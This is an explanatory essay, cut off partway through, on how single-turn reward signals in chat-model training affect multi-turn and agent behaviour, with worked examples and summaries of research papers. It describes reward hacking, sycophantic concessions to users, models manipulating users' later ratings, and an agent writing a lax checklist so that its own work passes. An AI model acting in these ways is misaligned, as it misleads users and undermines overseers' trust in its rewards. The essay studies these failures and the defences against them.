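# Single-turn reward signals and their effect on multi-turn agent behavior

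## How chat models are rewarded one reply at a time

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Part of the training consists of scoring the model's replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Each score usually covers a single reply. But people use the finished models in conversations that last dozens of messages, and as agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions such as searches, file edits or bookings.

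The mismatch matters because a score for a single reply can leave out the reply's later effects. Some researchers blame this omission for chatbots that increasingly give in to the user as a conversation goes on, or that answer each message but lose sight of the user's goal. Others think the omission has a safety benefit, because a model that is never rewarded for a reply's later effects gets no practice in steering people towards them. Both arguments depend on the details of the training.

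The basic unit is the *turn*, which is one user message and the model's reply or, for an agent, one action and the response it gets.

### From a preference to a reward

Before any scoring starts, developers train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Preference training follows, using comparisons between replies.

In a hypothetical conversation, a woman with $40,000 in savings asks a chatbot for a first-year budget for a small café. The model estimates the rent at $3,000 a month, which is about right for her town. She says this is far too high but gives no reason. The model apologises and halves the figure. She then asks whether she can afford to sign a lease, and the model answers yes, based on a rent of $1,500.

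When she objects, her message and everything before it become the prompt. The developers obtain two candidate replies. One apologises and halves the rent, while the other keeps the $3,000 and asks whether she has seen any listings. A rater, who may be a paid worker, a user or another language model, picks the better one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning reply is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only has to prefer it to the other reply.

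Many thousands of such labels go into a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. Then the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

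Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' labels most probable. A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance. Only differences in score matter, so a score of 5 can be interpreted only relative to the score of another reply to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of the rater. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) calls group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) a standard component of current pipelines. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. If four replies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, and the update makes the first reply more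 likely and the last less likely. Most recipes also penalise drifting too far from the initial model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the chat model π directly on the labelled pairs, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets how strongly training holds π close to it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the change in a reply's log-probability standing in for its score. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, developers now mostly use the check itself as the reward.

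A learned reward only approximates what the developers want, and with enough optimisation a model learns to earn high reward through behaviour they did not want. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the score on a separate test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

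*Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, can arise in the same way. The halved rent in the café conversation is sycophantic because the model drops a sound figure in response to *pushback*, a user's disagreement with a reply, with or without a new argument. If raters like the apology, the reward model learns to score it highly. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that labelling instructions tend to miss, and mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies.

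Human raters' liking for flattery cannot be the whole explanation, because preference training on single replies can raise sycophancy even when no human does the rating. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model, through its training stages. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. No human rater chose between the replies at the DPO stage. The pairs either set a strong model's reply against a weak model's or used GPT-4.1 as judge. The comparison did not vary the horizon, so it does not show whether the short horizon contributed to the increase.

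### How a ten-turn chat becomes a single-turn example

The prompt x in these formulas can be long. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, set out the usual conversion. Suppose a chat has ten turns, with user messages x₁ to x₁₀ and replies y₁ to y₁₀. The first nine turns and the tenth user message become one block of context:

$$x = \{x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_9, y_9, x_{10}\}$$

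The model writes candidates for the tenth reply (y₁₀), the rater or reward model compares them, and the update applies to y₁₀ alone. Training software masks the nine earlier replies, so they are fixed text, like the user's messages, and contribute nothing to the loss.

A developer can also train on the earlier replies by splitting a ten-turn chat into ten examples, one ending at each turn. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes preference-training data with a separate input for each assistant turn. Splitting the chat this way trains the model on every reply, but with a separate label for each. If something the model wrote at turn three makes the chat go wrong at turn ten, the third example does not include the later failure.

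In "single-turn" training, the model can therefore still read all nine earlier turns, and a rater can penalize it for contradicting them. But the training doesn't account for how a reply affects later turns. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe this setting formally as a contextual bandit with horizon H = 1. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the choice has no influence on which situation comes next.

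### Four separate choices

People use "single-turn" loosely for at least four decisions that a developer can make independently of one another. The café conversation shows the difference.

A *turn-level reward* scores a single reply, with the earlier conversation as context. A *conversation-level reward* scores a whole conversation or task after it ends. Suppose a user objects to a number, the model gives it up for no reason, and its later advice about a lease depends on that number. A rater who sees only the reply to the objection may find it courteous, while one who reads to the end sees the effect on the advice. The main obstacle to conversation-level rewards is the work of annotation. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that comparing two long conversations takes an annotator much more time and effort than comparing two replies, and that widely used preference datasets consist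 mostly of single-turn pairs or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. A reward model trained on such data will accept a whole transcript as input, but it has had little chance to learn what makes one transcript better than another.

**How far ahead the rater thinks.** A careful rater who sees only the reply to the objection can still reason that the woman is about to make decisions with this budget, and give the concession a lower score. This kind of score is *foresight approval*, in which the rater judges how useful a reply will be later without seeing what it led to. The reward is still turn-level, and its quality depends on how well the rater predicts the future.

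The *optimisation horizon* is how many turns ahead a later reward can be and still count for or against an earlier reply. Suppose the advice to sign the lease gets a very low score. Under the standard conversion, only that last reply becomes less likely, and the concession one turn earlier keeps whatever score it earned by itself. With a horizon of two turns, the low score would also count partly against the concession. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to do this with the algorithm PPO. The reward arrives only at the token that closes a sequence, and a learned estimate of future reward passes it back, so that every earlier token gets a non-zero advantage. A cruder way is to compute one advantage for the whole conversation and apply it to every reply, good or bad.

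*Myopic training* is training with a horizon of one turn. The term describes only how credit is assigned, so it applies whether the rater is thoughtful or careless.

In a dataset, another assistant may have written the earlier turns, and it may have answered the objection by standing by the $3,000. The model then practises answering the question about the lease after a firm reply that it would not have given itself. In use, it has to continue from its own concession. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between training histories and real ones covariate shift. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes static settings, where the histories are fixed, from interactive ones, where the model's reply changes the next message it receives.

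Interactive training requires someone to write the user's next message, and paying people to do this for millions of conversations would be too expensive. Developers instead use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user in training or testing. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B. The simulator and the chat model can continue a conversation from any point, and this continuation, called a *rollout*, shows what happens after a given reply.

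The four choices can be combined freely. In a second experiment, Baldo and colleagues let their counselling model hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so the histories came from the model's own conversations. The reward model still scored each reply separately, but the algorithm averaged the scores and applied one advantage to all the replies, so each reply's score affected the credit given to the others. Reward hacking still recurred, with similar curves and some of the same habits, such as asking several questions in one message. In this case, at least, the reward model was at fault, and neither a longer horizon nor realistic histories fixed the problem. However, four replies is a short conversation, and averaging the scores of individual replies is a weak substitute for judging the whole conversation.

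### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

Turn-level training still seems to be the default for ordinary chat. Baldo and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that models typically train on one user-facing reply at a time, and *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulated users, likewise describes optimisation from human feedback as generally limited to single-turn responses. These are researchers' remarks about their field, not surveys of the industry. Baldo and colleagues support theirs with papers from 2024 and 2025.

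Open models provide firmer evidence because their developers publish their training methods. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the DPO stage for the everyday chat version used 259,922 prompts, of which 10,000, just under 4%, came from two sets built for multi-turn conversation. The two conversations in each pair from those sets differ only in the last turn. The developers say a comparison across several turns would be ambiguous, since one conversation might be better at turn two and worse at turn four. The reinforcement learning that followed maximised the expected reward of one response to one prompt. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar set-up for a speech model, in which the reward model compares the model's reply with a reference reply under the same dialogue history.

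A model may do poorly in multi-turn chats because it saw too little multi-turn data or because its training rewarded only one reply at a time, and these two causes are easy to confuse. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answer at the end of a multi-turn chat with its own answer to the same request with no earlier conversation, so a 50% win rate would mean the chat did no harm. After DPO without multi-turn data, Olmo 3 7B won 35.0% of these comparisons. It won 41.2% when 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations were added to the training data, and 44.2% with 20,000 of a broader kind. The larger set closed more than half of the gap to 50%, even though the added preference pairs still trained only the final reply. This is a reason for caution before blaming poor multi-turn performance on myopic training.

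Tool-using agents are the main exception. The outcome of an agent's task is often easy to check (for example, whether the right table was booked), so nobody has to compare two long transcripts. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that researchers have extended GRPO and PPO to whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions and responses, for coding, web and reasoning agents. It also says pairwise preferences over long conversations are often impractical to collect. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a small-scale example in which two Qwen models were trained with GRPO on retail service and travel or restaurant bookings, using a simulated customer and a test of whether each task succeeded. Not all agents are trained this way. Olmo 3's chat version learned tool use by imitating about 228,000 recorded trajectories, none of which appear in its preference data.

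Public accounts of larger models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the chat model itself judges "policy trajectories" using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a single answer also counts as a trajectory, so the phrase does not establish that a score covers several user messages.

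*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, gives the company's fullest plain-language description of how it rewards its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them with a weighted set of reward signals and uses the ratings to update the model. The signals at the time included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This suggests that each reply is rewarded separately, but OpenAI did not disclose how often the prompt is the middle of a long chat, or whether later events in a chat affect the reward for an earlier reply. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human and AI raters in the latest models is unknown. When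 a commercial chatbot abandons a correct answer on the sixth objection, an outsider can measure the failure but cannot tell from the behaviour alone how many turns the company's training rewards covered.

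## What turn-level reward leaves out: the theory

One can work out what a one-turn horizon leaves out without knowing how a company trains its models. Gao and colleagues model a conversation with a set number of turns, H, as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of tasks with several steps in reinforcement learning.

### A conversation as a decision process

The *state* sₜ is the whole transcript up to and including the user's message at turn t. The *action* yₜ is the model's reply. Nobody can predict the user's next message, xₜ₊₁, exactly, so researchers treat it as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the transcript and the reply. Adding the reply and the new message to the transcript gives the next state. After the last turn, H, the complete conversation receives a reward r(s_{H+1}). The model is the *policy* π, which assigns a probability to every possible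 reply to a given transcript.

The long-run value of a reply is its *Q-value*:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_{H+1}) \;\big|\; s_t,\,y_t,\ \text{then continue with } \pi\,\big]$$

The Q-value of a reply yₜ is the average final reward if the model sends yₜ now and then continues as usual. Averaging the final rewards of many rollouts from that point gives an estimate. The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the average Q-value of the replies the model would give there. In the café conversation, halving the rent may please a rater but still have a low Q-value.

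Turn-level training treats the conversation as a contextual bandit, which keeps the state and the action but drops everything that follows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe the same choice using the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward three turns away counts for 73% of its full value. Training a chatbot one reply at a time amounts to setting γ to 0, so later rewards count for nothing. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision" for models that hold long dialogues.

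The shortcut does no harm if the highest-scoring reply in every state is also the one with the highest Q-value. Often it isn't.

### Answering or asking

Suppose a user uploads a customer list and asks an assistant to clean it up. There is a 60% chance that she wants consistent formatting and a 40% chance that she wants duplicates removed. Doing what she wants adds 1 to the reward, and each extra turn subtracts 0.1. The assistant can go ahead with the formatting or ask which she means. If it guesses wrong, she objects, and it repairs the mistake half the time. If it asks first, it succeeds 95% of the time.

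$$Q(\text{answer now}) = 0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times(0.5\times 1-0.1) = 0.76$$

$$Q(\text{ask first}) = 0.95\times 1-0.1 = 0.85$$

Asking is better, but a rater who sees only the two replies is comparing a finished list, which has a 60% chance of being the right one, with a question that hasn't produced a list yet. If the rater scores each reply only on what it delivers, the list gets 0.6 and the question gets 0. Training on that label makes the model more likely to give the list immediately, even though that option is worse, at 0.76.

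Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that something like this happens in practice. Annotators usually rank candidates for the next reply only. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models ask so few questions because this practice biases annotators towards complete but presumptuous answers. There is room for the problem to arise, since annotators had marked about 56% of the real Google queries in one of the paper's datasets as ambiguous.

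Asking is not always the better choice. If an extra turn cost more than 0.25 in the example, the model should answer straight away. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of how models clarify requests, includes such costs, and they change the models' ranking. Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 often identified the user's intent eventually but earned much lower rewards because of high costs or penalties, while GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned high rewards at low cost.

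The right label also depends on what the model will do later. Raise the chance of repairing a wrong guess from 50% to 90%, and answering at once is worth

$$0.6 + 0.4\times(0.9-0.1) = 0.92,$$

which beats asking. The two options are level at a repair rate of 72.5%. The request and the two candidate replies are identical in both cases, so a rater cannot find the right label by reading them more carefully. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* makes a similar point about a seller who opens with a very high price. The opening looks bad by itself but may be part of a good strategy.

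This complicates foresight approval, because the rater has to predict how this particular model will behave, and a model in training may be much worse at repairs than a competent human. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes an action's value when the best possible behaviour follows from its value under the behaviour that actually follows, and warns that confusing the two worsens learning. In the example, a rater who imagines an ideal assistant would value the immediate answer at 0.92 and prefer it, but if the model's real repair rate is 50%, the answer's actual value to the user is 0.76.

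### Covariate shift

A turn-level score also depends on which transcripts the model sees in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, train coding models on histories that another model wrote, and their analysis gives a precise form to the problem that Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. Let r̄(s) be the average turn-level score that the trained model would earn from transcript s. Training and use then optimise different averages:

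$$J_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_t^{\,\text{ref}}}\big[\bar r(s_t)\big],\qquad J_{\text{use}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_t^{\,\pi}}\big[\bar r(s_t)\big]$$

Here d^ref is the distribution of transcripts in the dataset, and d^π is the distribution of transcripts that the trained model produces in its own conversations. Both averages use the same scoring rule but different transcripts, so a model can do very well on the first and badly on the second.

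Small differences accumulate over a conversation. Suppose the model has a 5% chance at each turn of writing something unlike anything in the dataset. After nine turns, the chance that the transcript still resembles the training data is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. In the other 37% of conversations, the model is continuing from a history unlike any it was trained on. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between the two averages is at most proportional to H√η, where H is the length of the conversation and η limits how far the trained model's replies may drift from those of the model that wrote the histories. Doubling the length or quadrupling the allowed drift doubles this bound.

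Letting a model generate its own histories reduces the distribution shift, but the reward still covers only one turn. The café chatbot might learn to notice its bad figure and correct it, but the reward for its concession still wouldn't depend on what happened in later turns.

Sampling from the current model also misses conversations that the model would not produce. If the model never asks a question, for example, no sampled transcript will show a user answering one. The performance guarantee that Gao and colleagues prove for their own multi-turn method compares the trained model only with policies whose conversations the method's sampling would also reach.

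### When scoring single turns loses nothing

The problem in the customer list example was the label used to score each reply. If each reply were instead scored by its Q-value under the current model, 0.76 for answering and 0.85 for asking, ordinary single-turn training would correctly push the model toward asking.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* proves this in general, using a classical result about policy improvement. Take a new model π′ whose replies to every possible transcript have, on average, at least as high a Q-value under the old model π as the old replies did. Then π′ does at least as well as π over whole conversations, from any opening message. The reason is that the difference between the two models splits into one term per turn. Without discounting, it is

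$$V^{\pi'}(s_1)-V^{\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over conversations that the new model has. If no term is negative on average, neither is the sum.

Later outcomes determine the Q-values, so this method rewards or penalizes replies for their later effects. It is therefore not myopic training, even though it can run on the same software, and it gives up whatever safety benefit comes from not rewarding replies this way.

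The proof assumes exact Q-values, but in practice a reward model must estimate them from finished conversations. If its estimates can be off by up to ε, the worst-case loss from an update is 2ε/(1 − γ), assuming the training step works perfectly. With γ = 0.9, the setting in the paper's experiments, an error of 0.01 could cause a loss of 0.2. Such a loss is unlikely, because the errors would have to favor the worse reply turn after turn. Still, the margins between replies can be narrow. In the example, asking is worth only 0.09 more than answering, so an error of 0.05 in each estimate could reverse the ranking.

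**Why the estimates become outdated.** Q^π describes the current model, and training changes that model. Suppose the customer-list assistant learns to ask questions while its repair rate rises from 50% to 90%. The old scores still rank asking above answering, so the user gets 0.85. That is better than the original 0.76, but answering would now give her 0.92. The opposite case is more harmful. If answering was the right choice at a repair rate of 90%, and unrelated training then lowers that rate to 50%, the old scores still reward an answer now worth 0.76 over a question worth 0.85.

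*Iterative Policy Optimization* deals with this by deploying each new model, collecting fresh conversations and refitting the Q-values. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) updates the turns in reverse order, so that training on each turn accounts for improvements already made to later ones. For the customer list, this would mean training the repair first, then the decision whether to ask.

**Raters who already think ahead.** Knox and colleagues describe a way for ordinary preference data to work without any Q-values. They define a reply's *optimal advantage* as

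$$A^*(s,y)=Q^*(s,y)-V^*(s),$$

where the stars mean that the best possible behaviour follows. The best reply in each state has an optimal advantage of zero, and every other reply has a negative one. Suppose raters compare replies by this quantity, so that the reward model learns it. The highest available score is then zero in every state, now and later, so the model can never gain by accepting a lower score in this turn for a higher one afterwards. Choosing the top-scoring reply each time is optimal, and setting γ to 0 does no damage.

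This might explain why turn-level training has worked as well as it has. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a model based on long-run regret fits human choices better than one based on the reward collected within the segments people compare. But the 2023 paper's experiments used small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences, so they are weak evidence about people rating chatbots. Knox also co-wrote the paper on clarifying questions, which suggests that raters may undervalue a reply whose benefit comes a turn later. Optimal advantage assumes ideal behaviour afterwards, so even a perfectly far-sighted rater can mislabel a reply from a model that is bad at repairing its mistakes.

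**Recoverable mistakes.** Some tasks hardly need foresight. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) calls writing code "one-step recoverable" because a model can in principle write the correct program in a single turn, however bad its previous attempt was. A bad program then reduces the total reward only by what it loses on its own turn, so the model can write the best program it can each time.

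Chen and colleagues built their training method on this property. It raised the scores of two models with 8 billion parameters by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and matched two methods that trained on complete multi-turn attempts. The method assumes that models can always recover. Real models cannot, so the researchers kept only recorded attempts in which at least one program was correct. They also found that recovery depends on accurate feedback. When they inserted wrong test results, models abandoned correct programs to satisfy the false tests, as the café chatbot abandoned a sound rent.

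Conversations vary a great deal in how easily a user can undo the results. A user can easily ask for a second draft of a letter, but she would have trouble getting out of a lease.

### How preference training raises sycophancy

A short horizon does not explain why the café chatbot's concession earned a high score in the first place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, address that question with a theory of how a bias in preference data becomes a larger bias in the trained model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

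They consider prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that do not. For convenience, call the second group corrections. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

where k is the optimisation pressure, the inverse of the β in the DPO formula. A higher k allows more movement towards high-reward replies.

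Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight e^{kr} among the starting model's replies. In other words, training raises sycophancy when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with the most weight. Let p be the starting model's rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. The change in the rate is

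$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the café chatbot initially gives in to the objection 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every concession one point above every correction. Training raises the rate to 54% with k = 1 and to 76% with k = 2. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the increase is much smaller for a model that rarely gives in. If the chatbot initially gave in 1% of the time, the same reward at k = 1 would raise the rate only to 2.7%.

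When the pressure is low, training makes the group with the higher average reward more common. At higher pressure, a few very high-scoring replies can matter more than the average. Suppose all concessions score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections have the lower average, 0.3, and at k = 0.5 training makes concessions more common. At k = 1, the few high-scoring corrections carry enough weight to make concessions rarer. More optimisation therefore does not always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

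The reward model can learn whether to prefer agreeing or correcting replies only from comparisons that pair one of each. If it can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the difference in mean reward between the two groups equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, averaged over these pairs. A positive average means that low-pressure training will increase sycophancy.

The log-odds matter because agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward than correction. If 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections a higher average reward.

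Real reward models do not reproduce preferences exactly, so Shapira and colleagues add a margin of error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the bias must exceed 0.22 in log-odds, roughly a 55–45 preference, to guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement.

Raters may favor agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it bears on the open question Lambert mentions of who should judge.

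They also see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with feedback from written rules or other models. But Olmo 3 became more sycophantic without human raters, which is a reason to doubt that this is enough. The mathematical argument requires only that the data favor agreement, whatever the source of that preference.

**The proposed correction.** Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is

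$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the café example this is exactly one point, which removes the concession's advantage and brings the rate back down from 54% to 30%. Among the policies that satisfy this limit, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But it is no less sycophantic than the starting model, because the limit only rules out an increase.

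The penalty requires a detector that can recognise when the model agrees with the user and when the user's belief is false. Both are difficult when people imply their views instead of stating them, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the correction, but it cites an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

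To measure how common harmful reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's earlier answer with "Are you sure?"

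They then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version trained without it.

The test is stronger evidence for the predicted direction than for the 30–40% figure. The two sets of instructions may have produced differences in tone or length as well as in agreement, and the analysis did not control for tone or length. The three reward models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much larger ones. Even in this test, the reward was higher for correction than for agreement on most prompts.

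The prompt x can be a long dialogue, so the theorems apply to a reply at turn six as well as to one at turn one. But they only cover optimising a single reply with the earlier turns fixed, so they show how training can raise the chance of agreement at a given turn without implying that the chance grows from turn to turn. For the chance to grow, the reward would have to favour agreement more strongly after repeated objections, or one concession would have to make the next more likely.

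It is also easy to misread a rising failure rate as a sign that the model gives in more readily as the conversation goes on. If a model has a constant 20% chance of giving in to each objection, it has a 67% chance of giving in at least once over five objections. A test that counts only whether the model ever gave in will show a rising curve, even though its behaviour at each turn has not changed.

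The theory also does not imply that a short horizon causes sycophancy. Raters who like agreeable replies may also like agreeable conversations. If a developer sampled several whole conversations and kept the one with the highest rating, the same kind of covariance would make agreement more common. A longer horizon would reduce sycophancy only if the final ratings or outcomes penalised the bad lease more than they rewarded the pleasant chat.

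## Why short-sighted training might be safer: the argument and the objections

When later ratings count towards an earlier reply, the model can get more reward by influencing the person who will give those ratings, and better labels do not remove this incentive.

Suppose training credits a reply with the ratings of the next twenty turns. A reply can raise those ratings by making the rest of the conversation more useful, or by making the user easier to please, for example by soothing worries she ought to keep. The update depends only on the ratings, so training reinforces both. With a one-turn horizon, a reply gets no credit for raising later ratings by making the user easier to please. The same reasoning applies to a model that tampers with how someone will judge its later work.

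### When the user's judgement can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically by letting the reward depend on the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can alter. In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the best policy is to leave him alone when only one step counts and to convert him when three or more do.

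Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the person has two states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average rating after the change would exceed the best average available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

The theorem does not distinguish manipulation from education. A student who hates the first lessons in a subject but later loves it could produce the same numbers as Bob, and a one-step horizon would discourage those lessons too.

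A short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait, another of the paper's examples, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so it is the best choice with a one-step horizon and a poor one with a longer horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. The case for myopic training therefore has to be that it discourages influence that lowers reward now and raises it later.

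### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Converting Bob would improve long-run performance whether or not the training algorithm can respond to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. They were worried about systems that change their own inputs. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic algorithm is supposed to hide that incentive.

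This was tested with a small game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Permanent cooperation therefore averages 0 points per round, and permanent defection averages −½. An agent trained with γ = 0 should still defect, because only the current reward counts, and agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method did defect.

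Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although each agent's updates were still myopic. Selection between agents favoured those whose earlier moves had left them in a good position.

Hiding the incentive could fail even without selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now includes a point that came from the previous move.

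These are toy games, and developers do not train chat models this way, but they do choose between versions of a model. If a company rewarded each reply only for its immediate effect, then released whichever version kept users talking longest over a month, that choice could favour long-range influence even though the training updates had not rewarded it. Claims about the safety of a one-turn horizon therefore have to cover the whole development process.

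Krueger and colleagues also caution that hiding an incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to protect those preferences, so they may still change as a side effect.

### MONA: no reward from later turns, but approval for foresight

A purely myopic agent may be safe because it is useless. *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), proposes a way to train an agent to take actions with later benefits while keeping its horizon short. It aims to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent can get an undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps.

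In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best reply y to the transcript sₜ is the one that maximises

$$r(s_t,y)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{H}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,y_j)\right]$$

The sum contains the rewards of all later turns. In MONA, the best reply maximises

$$r^{I}(s_t,y)+r^{A}(s_t,y)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the foresight approval, an overseer's estimate of the reply's later usefulness.

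Suppose the café owner asks an agent to write a checklist for judging budgets and then to write a budget, which she will grade against the checklist. She gives a thorough checklist 0.9 and a lax one 0.8. The agent's budget would earn 0.6 against the thorough checklist and 1 against the lax one. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds the two grades, so it favours the lax checklist, which totals 1.8 against 1.5 for the thorough one. MONA favours the thorough checklist because it compares only the grades for the checklists themselves. This works even if the owner doesn't realise that a lax checklist would let the agent cheat, as long as she grades it slightly lower.

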